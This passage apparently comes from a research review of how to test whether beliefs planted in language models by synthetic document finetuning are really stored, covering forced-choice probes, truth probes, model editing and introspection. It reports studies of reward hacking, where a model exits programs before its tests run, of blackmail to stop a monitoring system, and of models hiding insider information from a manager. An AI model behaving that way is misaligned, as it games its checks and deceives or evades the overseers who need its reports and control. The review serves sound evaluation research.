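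Slocum and colleagues found that SDF works at least as well in larger models, but they tested this with direct questions and Context Comparison, not the indirect tasks. Sutradhar and Roger trained 25 copies of Qwen3-8B, each on 10,000 varied documents that planted one fact, and used them as the standard for indirect tasks. Their prompt-conditioned model, also built on Qwen3-8B, came close to that standard on causal questions and Fermi estimates. A planted claim can therefore affect indirect reasoning in a model as small as 8 billion parameters.

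Whether a model's answer follows the planted belief also depends on the task. In another experiment, Tian and Rizoiu asked models trained on false facts which currency a country's capital uses. In one condition, the model gave only the currency. In the other, it had to name the capital first. One model trained to treat Berlin as Chile's capital answered "Chilean peso" in the first condition, but "Berlin" and then "Euro" in the second.

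Across 231 questions to three models with 1.5 billion parameters, the models gave the planted city's currency or other attribute 63 times when they named the capital first and once when they gave only the answer. Truthfully trained models never gave it in either condition. Only four questions met the researchers' strict checks that the model knew all the necessary facts, so the exact rates mean little. But the large difference suggests that a planted claim affects a later answer more often once the model has stated it.

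Without that step, the model can retrieve Chile's currency directly and never use its capital. The game's yes-or-no questions also give the model no room to write "Berlin" first. The tasks in Slocum and colleagues' study, however, let it write 450°F into a recipe or calculation and use that number in what it writes next.

Variety in the documents and the chance to state the claim first are the two best explanations, but nobody has tested them together. Researchers could plant the same false capital in two models, using repeated sentences for one and varied documents about embassies, ministries and train journeys for the other. They could then run the game on both models, with and without having them name the capital first.

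### A planted belief that failed to guide later training

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) used a different measure of whether a belief has consequences. They planted a belief in a model, trained the model further on something related, and checked whether the belief affected what the model learned.

Jose and Stastny planted a belief about reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. A model that learns to do this can become misaligned in other ways, such as deceiving users. Instructing the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable can prevent this broader misalignment. Jose and Stastny wanted to know whether a belief planted beforehand would work as well as the instruction.

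The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents totaling 200 million tokens, ten times as many tokens as Slocum and colleagues used per claim. The documents described an imaginary history in which AI developers came to value reward hacking because it reveals flaws in their tests. They made factual claims, such as that certain industry standards exist, and a value judgment.

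The model expressed the planted belief significantly more often than the original model on every behavioral test:

- *Direct tests:* 39 forced-choice questions with two options, 40 open-ended questions, comparison of the false and true contexts, and questions about its opinion of reward hacking.
- *Indirect tests:* 40 downstream tasks and 40 questions about causal implications.
- *Challenges:* a warning that it had learned something false, a request to criticize its own answer, and a debate.
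- *Judgments of conduct:* ratings of reward-hacking code, presented either as its own or as another model's.

Jose and Stastny then trained the model by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests. The model could get a reward only by cheating, for instance by ending the program before the tests ran. It eventually cheated in nearly all its solutions.

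The planted belief didn't reduce the model's misalignment. On a misalignment score averaged over ten measures, four runs with the planted belief scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and five runs without it scored between 0.25 and 0.36. If the belief made no difference, the probability that all four runs with it would score higher than all five without it would be 1 in 126 (0.008). Training with the acceptance instruction kept misalignment low in the original model.

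One of the ten measures, which tests whether a model will use blackmail to stop a monitoring system, was already high before the reinforcement learning. Without that measure, the score rose from 0.298 to 0.432 in the model with the planted belief and from 0.265 to 0.298 in the original. So the documents changed the outcome of later training, but in the opposite direction from the one intended.

Jose and Stastny suggest that SDF can add a new association more easily than it can override an old one. To test this, they wrote 19,000 documents claiming that models that hack rewards tend to judge actions by their consequences. After the same reinforcement learning, the model gave moral reasons based on consequences much more often. Neither the documents nor the reinforcement learning had this effect alone.

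Other explanations are possible. The example document praises systems that find loopholes *and report them*, but the model in training only exploited them, so its belief might not have applied to what it was learning to do. It did, however, rate its own hacking outputs more favorably. The documents may also have strengthened the link between reward hacking and misalignment just by discussing the subject at length, as the researchers suspect. They didn't train a matched control on documents with the ordinary, critical view of reward hacking, which would help to separate these effects. The study also covers only one model and one training environment.

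The model applied the planted belief in practical tasks and defended it in debate, but neither result predicted how it would respond to further training. This limits what researchers can conclude from ordinary tests of indirect use.

### A better test of belief or a harder test of reasoning?

A model uses a planted claim in a decision only if it recalls the claim without being asked about it, draws the right inference from it and doesn't reach its answer in some other way. The final choice doesn't show which of these conditions failed. Only the first clearly concerns the planted claim, so an indirect test is a better test of belief than a direct question only if researchers can check the other two.

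The matched control in the game provides one such check. After truthful training, Qwen3.5-9B led to the true capital on 99.4% of boards, and after false training it still did so on 96.1%. Since the control answered the questions well, poor reasoning can't explain why the model rarely picked the planted capital after false training. The false statements had changed how it completed sentences about capitals, but its yes-or-no answers still followed the truth. Task difficulty is a much more serious problem for Qwen2.5-0.5B, whose control led to the true capital on only 56.5% of boards.

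The same split appears on some direct questions. In an exploratory run, Tian and Rizoiu trained Qwen2.5-1.5B so strongly on planted false capitals that it gave them on all 55 prompts, including 11 that supplied the true capital. It still chose the true capital on nine of 11 multiple-choice questions and rejected all 11 false statements it was asked to judge. None of these questions required a chain of reasoning, so narrow learning of the claim can cause the gap even when the test is easy.

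Researchers could measure the difficulty of an indirect task by putting the planted claim in the prompt of the control and instructing it to use the claim. The result is a rough ceiling for what the model can do with the claim when retrieval is no obstacle. They could then compute

carry-over = (F − C) / (K − C)

where F is the rate of planted choices after false training, C the control's ordinary rate, and K the control's rate with the claim in its prompt. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, F is 21.3% and C is 6.9%. If K were 50%, the carry-over would be 14.4/43.1, or about one third. For Qwen3.5-9B, with a K of 95%, it would be under 3%. Both values of K are invented, but they show how the same rise could mean much more in a model that finds the task hard.

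It would also help to teach the model a true but unfamiliar fact, using the same number and variety of documents. If that fact didn't affect the model's decisions either, the more likely explanation would be that this kind of training teaches facts too narrowly for the task, and the result would be little evidence about whether the model rejects falsehoods.

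## When does a choice show what is stored inside the model?

A forced-choice probe measures behavior, but researchers often want to know what training has changed inside the model. To get from one to the other, they need three premises:

1. The model chose the planted answer over the true one.
2. Nothing in the prompt supplied the planted claim.
3. Without the false training, the model would not have chosen the planted answer.

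If all three conditions hold, the training left something in the weights that favors the planted answer. That alone does not show that the model holds the claim as true.

### What supports each premise

To show that the model prefers the planted answer, researchers need to swap the options, check both scoring rules and look at more than one reply. Random sampling can produce an answer that the model ranks lower. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, gave two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, an equipment log and asked yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it recorded more than five warnings. In most cases the models gave the true answer the higher probability, but where the sampling settings allowed the false answer, about one reply in five was false. A single reply that gives the planted answer could likewise be a result of random sampling.

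Even a prompt with only a question and two options contains the planted answer, and training can change how a model uses what is in its prompt. Sutradhar and Roger's prompt-conditioned training, for example, stored only a habit of accepting facts from the prompt. A model could similarly learn to pick the more surprising of two options, and it would then choose 450°F without having learned anything about cakes. Testing the model with false options that nobody planted would reveal this habit.

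The matched control, trained with several random seeds, shows what the model would have chosen without the falsehoods. It also makes the conclusion about the weights hard to avoid, because a model's probabilities depend only on its weights and the text it is reading. Write M(θ, x) for the margin that a model with weights θ shows on prompt x, and compare the falsely trained model (F) with the control (C):

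D = M(θ_F, x) − M(θ_C, x)

The prompt is the same in both terms, so any difference comes from the weights. If D is positive across repeated runs, the false documents are the likely cause. D can be positive even if both models still choose 350°F. For example, if the margins are −2.5 for the falsely trained model and −6.8 for the control, D is 4.3, so the training has left something in the model that favors 450°F.

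What is stored could be a raised probability for the phrase "450°F" in any sentence, a link between cakes and 450°F, a tendency to play someone who believes the claim, or a belief. Only further tests can distinguish these. A model instructed to pretend scored 100% on four belief tests, and models that almost always chose a false capital rarely acted on it in a game.

### A choice that didn't exist until someone asked

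When a probe seems to reveal something stored in a model, the probe itself may have created it. In a guessing game, Shkolnikov showed the two models ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". When later asked which option they had chosen, the models gave answers that ranged over all ten.

The answers can't have reflected an earlier choice. The models' weights were fixed and the text was identical in every run, since Shkolnikov's software had written even the word "DONE". Every run was therefore in the same state before the question. If one run answered "3" and another "7", the difference arose only when the software sampled the answer. Shkolnikov uses "deferred commitment" for the mistake of treating such an answer as evidence of an earlier choice.

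The models could keep to a secret choice when the text contained one. In another version, the prompt stated that the secret choice was option 8, and the models gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. Each option also had a two-digit value, and when Shkolnikov asked for the value instead of the option number, both models got it right in all 160 cases.

Luo and colleagues asked models about a secret choice at several points in a game and interpreted the changing answers as drift in the models' internal beliefs. Shkolnikov found similar drift when the prompt only told the model to choose, but almost none when the prompt stated the choice. The answers may therefore have changed because the models had not stored a choice in the first place.

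Shkolnikov also let random sampling pick an option and left that answer in the conversation. The models' later answers followed it about 99% of the time, and their explanations gave reasons for it, although chance had produced it.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly in one conversation can make a planted belief look firmer than it is. Suppose the cake model is equally likely to choose 450°F or 350°F when first asked, and is then asked nine more times. If each later answer has a 99% chance of repeating the one before it, about 91% of such conversations will contain ten identical answers, even though the model initially favored neither temperature. Starting a new conversation for each question avoids this.

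### From a secret number to a planted fact

The guessing game gives no reason to doubt that training can store a planted fact. Runs of the game were identical before the question, whereas a falsely trained model and its matched control already have different weights. If they answer the same question differently, the source of the difference was already in those weights.

A choice can show what is stored inside a model even if the model hadn't settled on an answer in advance. For example, if a model favors 7 in every conversation when asked to pick a number, its weights hold a tendency towards 7, even though it hadn't chosen 7 before being asked. A planted belief, as defined here, is a stable tendency of this kind.

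A model's choice may not show exactly what claim it has stored, because the model may work out its answer from the question and the options. Suppose the false documents taught it only that most people bake cakes at too low a temperature. Given a choice between 350°F and 450°F, it would pick 450°F because that is higher. The researcher would record a belief in 450°F, but the model might have picked 425°F or 500°F just as readily if offered instead. Offering those temperatures too, or comparing the probabilities the model assigns to them without listing any options, would show how specific the learned claim is.

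The wording of a question can also change the size of the measured effect. In another of Shkolnikov's experiments, the models played a stock trader who had received inside information and had to tell a manager whether they had received any. They were more inclined to hide it from a manager who didn't already know. When the manager didn't know, Gemma's preference for hiding it rose by 59 percentage points with positively worded questions, but by only 8 with negatively worded ones. Researchers who ask whether a planted claim is true should therefore also ask whether it is false.

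### Reading the activations

Linear probes let researchers examine a model's activations as well as its choices. Slocum and colleagues trained probes to separate true statements from false ones, using activations from one layer of Llama 70B on 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions. They turned each question about a planted claim into two statements, one ending in the planted answer and one in the true answer. They counted a success when the probe labeled the planted statement true and the true statement false.

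SDF usually passed this test, except with the most egregious claims. But a system prompt asserting the claim usually passed too, so the rule about prompts also applies to activations. If the prompt contains the claim, a positive result from this probe doesn't show that the claim is stored in the weights.

Slocum and colleagues also devised a stricter test called adversarial probing. They planted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a single copy of Llama 3.1 8B, and included 20 facts they hadn't planted in the test. They trained a probe to separate true from false on 59 of these 60 subjects, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each subject. If the planted falsehoods share a feature that sets them apart from truths, the probe has a good chance of finding it. The method resembles Roger's proposed test, except that a small classifier outside the model does the learning.

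| Planted claim | Standard probe | Adversarial probe |
|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | Usually labels it true | Detects none of the falsehoods |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | Usually labels it true | Misses three of five |
| Subtle | Usually labels it true | Generally detects the falsehood |
| Egregious | Labels it true less often | Generally detects the falsehood |

The pattern matches the behavioral results, although with 20 false claims in four classes, the exact counts mean little.

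Even when the probe can pick out a planted falsehood, the model may still believe it. Slocum and colleagues warn that the activations for false claims may differ from those for true ones because of an accident of the training text. They examined one adversarial probe with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features that are easier to interpret. The probe used features for true and false, but also some that respond to hypothetical scenarios and others that respond to how ordinary a text is. It may therefore have partly been detecting the surprised tone of the synthetic documents.

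Including planted true facts limits this problem. When Slocum and colleagues left them out, the probe detected more of the claims about events before the cutoff but still missed all those about later events.

The probe's failure doesn't prove belief either, because it tested for only a single linear pattern in one layer. A different classifier might have found a difference elsewhere.

### What has a truth probe learned?

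A probe that separates true statements from false ones may be detecting something other than truth. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained small neural networks as probes on the activations of Meta's LLaMA 30B. Such probes can learn more complicated patterns than linear ones. They were right 81% to 83% of the time on scientific facts, a subject they hadn't been trained on, depending on the layer.

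Levinstein and Herrmann then negated the statements, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, worse than guessing. They next added the original scientific facts and some negated statements about companies to the training set, but accuracy on the negated scientific facts rose only to between 53% and 60%. The probes had apparently learned something that correlates with truth in simple positive sentences.

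One possibility on their list is "true or asserted in textbooks". This would be a particular problem for planted facts, because some synthetic documents are invented textbooks. A probe that detects whether textbooks assert a claim could label it true even if the model does not treat it as true.

Levinstein and Herrmann also tested contrast-consistent search, a method that trains a probe without labels. The probe reads a statement and its negation and gives them probabilities p⁺ and p⁻. Training minimizes

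(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to 1. The second pushes the smaller one towards 0, so that the probe can't give 0.5 every time. But a probe that gives 1 to every sentence without "not" and 0 to every sentence with it satisfies both terms perfectly. Several of their probes did almost exactly this, despite a step meant to hide the grammatical difference, and accuracy ranged from 50% to 57%.

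Even an accurate probe may extract information that the model doesn't use. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to having an uncle who is always wrong about the stock market. Reversing his predictions gives accurate forecasts, but he doesn't believe those forecasts or invest by them.

They therefore adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for saying that a pattern of activations represents truth. The pattern must carry information about truth, the model must use the pattern, and it must be possible for the pattern to be wrong. Planting a falsehood tests the last condition well, because a pattern that represents what the model takes to be true should change for 450°F after the planting, even though the facts haven't changed. To test whether the model uses the pattern, researchers have to alter the activations and see whether the model's choice changes.

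These failures come from one older model and don't show that every truth probe fails. Shkolnikov cites newer work by Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), who report that some activations are sensitive to truth and that altering them affects the model. Slocum and colleagues also checked that their standard probes worked on other sets of simple true and false statements. Negation would still be an easy check to add. A probe that labels "Cakes bake best at 450°F" true should label "Cakes don't bake best at 450°F" false.

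### Traces of the subject

Comparing a model's activations before and after finetuning, even on unrelated text, can reveal what the training was about. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran models on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and averaged the change in activations at each of the first five tokens. They translated these averages into words and added them to the activations as the model wrote. For a small model trained on the false baking documents, the words included "culinary" and "masterful", and with the averages added, the model responded to an unrelated writing prompt with text about a method for baking cakes.

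They then gave such results to GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had learned. They tested 33 finetuned models, 20 of which had a planted false claim.

| What GPT-5 could use | Identified the broad aim of the training | Earned one of the top two grades |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and up to 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Up to 50 prompts, no activation differences | 39% | 1% |

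Naming the subject of a false claim counted as identifying the broad aim, while higher grades required specific false facts. The differences were therefore much more reliable evidence that a model had learned about cakes than that it had learned to bake them at 450°F. A matched control would probably produce similar differences, because its documents are also about cakes.

A missing trace doesn't show that the claim is missing. Minder and colleagues think the traces come from overfitting. In their explanation, a model trained only on documents about one subject can predict them better by always favouring that subject. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary web text, as Slocum and colleagues do, removed most of the trace, and GPT-5 could no longer reliably name the subject. It also weakened the planted claims, most clearly in Llama 3.2 1B and much less in the other two models in this experiment.

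### When a model writes one answer and chooses another

In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that a choice can reveal more about a model's memory than a written answer does. They used three editing algorithms to replace Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to 1,000 questions. The new answers were correct according to the dataset, unlike planted falsehoods. For example, one edit changed the model's answer to who discovered the asteroid 14 Irene from Aubert to John Russell Hind.

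Gu and colleagues had the model answer in its own words and also choose between the old answer and the new one, sometimes with "uncertain" as a third option. The margin in the table is the log-probability of the new answer minus that of the old one, measured with no options shown.

| Editing algorithm | Wrote the new answer | Average margin | Chose the new answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | – | 33.7% |
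| AlphaEdit | 78.0% | 14.40 | 79.4% |
| RLEdit | 72.5% | 8.17 | 41.9% |
| UltraEdit | 58.5% | 2.95 | 37.3% |

After RLEdit, the model wrote the new answer to most questions but chose it only 8 points more often than the unedited model did. Gu and colleagues call this "surface compliance" and conclude that the model imitates the new answer without a real change to its memory.

The results suggest that different forced-choice formats are not interchangeable. A margin of 8.17 makes the new answer about 3,500 times as probable as the old one, but the model often still picked the old one from a list. General damage from the editing doesn't easily explain this, because the model picked the new answer most often after AlphaEdit's edits, even though AlphaEdit noticeably lowered its scores on general tests.

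But the conclusion about memory goes further than the evidence. Written answers, margins and choices are all outputs of the same weights, and Gu and colleagues didn't examine the activations. The weights may hold both answers. The question alone could bring out Hind, and a list that contains Aubert could bring out Aubert. Davidson and colleagues' models likewise accepted both an old invented fact and its replacement. If the weights do hold both answers here, neither format shows the one "real" stored answer.

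A test could also easily miss a stored change if the prompt includes a passage supporting one of the answers. When Gu and colleagues added a passage supporting the old answer, the model edited with AlphaEdit chose the new answer 5.9% of the time, down from 79.4% without the passage and below the unedited model's 14.0% with the same passage. A passage supporting the new answer raised the rate to between 88% and 94% for all the models, edited or not.

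In a last experiment, Gu and colleagues changed the answers a second time, to false ones, and then restored the first new answers. AlphaEdit's rate was 79.4% after the first round but 56.8% after the restoration. The target answers were the same both times, so the intervening edits must have left some effect in the weights. Gu and colleagues believe this effect is a trace of the conflicting answers, but it could also be general damage from thousands of edits. A control with the same number of unrelated edits would help distinguish these explanations.

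### Can a model report its own internal states?

In their choice test, Gu and colleagues told the model to answer from its own memories. Whether a model can examine itself in this way is a separate and disputed question.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) tested whether several Claude models could detect a concept added to their activations. To get the pattern for text in capitals, for example, Lindsey recorded the activations for a prompt in capitals and subtracted those for a comparison prompt. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts", added the pattern to its activations and asked whether it detected anything. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the publicly released models reported one.

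The models reported injections immediately, before they had written anything that could have revealed the concept. In a related experiment, they could copy a sentence correctly and also name a concept injected while they were reading it. In another, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply. The model called the word an accident, but accepted it as intended if Lindsey had also injected the concept of bread into its earlier activations.

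Lindsey says a model's report shows introspection only if it is accurate, depends on the internal state it describes, and doesn't rely on the model reading its own output. The report must also come from an internal representation of that state, such as a representation of having a thought about bread. Lindsey acknowledges having only indirect evidence that this last condition is met.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) suggests that the models may only be noticing that something is odd. The researchers repeated the injection test on open models and added a condition in which they told the model, in the prompt, that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B detected some injections and rarely reported one in normal trials, as Claude had. But both models also reported injections when only the text was unusual. When the researchers added an option for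 manipulated text, neither model could reliably distinguish it from an injection.

They couldn't test the Claude models that Lindsey used, which may do better. Lindsey's copying experiment also suggests that Claude can distinguish an injected concept from the text, and a general sense that something is odd wouldn't easily explain that.

Singh and colleagues also re-examined an experiment on beliefs by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues. The original experiment used activations to score how strongly a model favored a fact it knew, such as Paris being the capital of France, when the prompt named another city. The model then had to predict which of three levels its own score fell into. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the model's initial representations of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", before the model had processed any context. The classifier was right 50% of the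 time for Llama 3 70B and 57% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with 46% and 48% for the models themselves. The models could therefore have done as well by relying on simple properties of the names, such as how common they are. The same check would be useful for a truth probe on planted facts, which should do better than a classifier that sees only the words.

Singh and colleagues argue that better controls would not settle the matter. In a test of introspection, the input t must at least carry little information about the correct report y, while the model's internal state h(t) must carry a lot. But even a model that passes such a test may not be introspecting, because everything a language model does depends on its internal states. For example, a model uses an internal representation of sentiment to label a film review as positive, but nobody calls that introspection.

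They use "introspection" in the strong sense to mean a second process that monitors the first. A model could give the same report with or without such a process, so they argue that behavior alone can't show whether it has one and that researchers need evidence about the mechanism. They cite Macar and colleagues, who found a circuit for detecting anomalies in Gemma 3 27B but couldn't determine whether it monitors the model's own processing.

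Researchers can show that a fact is stored even if the model has no access to its own states. A question about how hot an oven should be is about ovens, so the model can answer it without examining itself. Slocum and colleagues' models, for instance, readily used planted claims that they could almost never identify as planted. The evidence for storage comes from the matched control, which shows that the choices changed when researchers changed the weights in a known way. Singh and colleagues' argument matters when the question is about the model itself, such as "Do you really believe this?", because researchers can't treat the answer as a direct reading of the weights.

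### Conditions for inferring a stored belief

The first seven rows concern whether training stored the planted claim. The next two concern whether the model treats the claim as true, and the last two apply only to evidence from activations.

| Condition | Mistaken for memory if the condition fails | Test that detects the failure |
|---|---|---|
| The preference is real | A random draw, or a preference for a position or an answer length | Read the probabilities or ask many times; swap the options; use both scoring rules |
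| Earlier answers don't influence later ones | The model's agreement with its own first answer | Start a new conversation for each question |
| The prompt doesn't support the claim | A passage or instruction in the prompt | Remove it and ask again |
| The falsehoods caused the difference | Prior knowledge, forgetting or an accident of one training run | Matched controls with several random seeds |
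| The preference is for this claim | A habit of choosing false or surprising options | False options that nobody planted |
| The preference depends on the question | Familiarity with a phrase | The same options under a question they don't fit |
| The model has learned this particular answer | An answer worked out from the options | Similar false answers, such as 425°F and 500°F; probabilities without listed options |
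| The model isn't playing along | A role learned in training or set by the prompt | Say that the role-play is over; give good evidence against the claim |
| The model uses the claim | A narrow association that affects only direct questions | Tasks that depend on the claim but don't mention it |
| The internal signal concerns truth | The subject, the style of the documents or the words in the statement | Negated statements; true facts planted in the same way; a classifier that sees only the words |
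| The model uses the internal signal | Information that only the probe uses | Alter the activations and see whether the choice changes |
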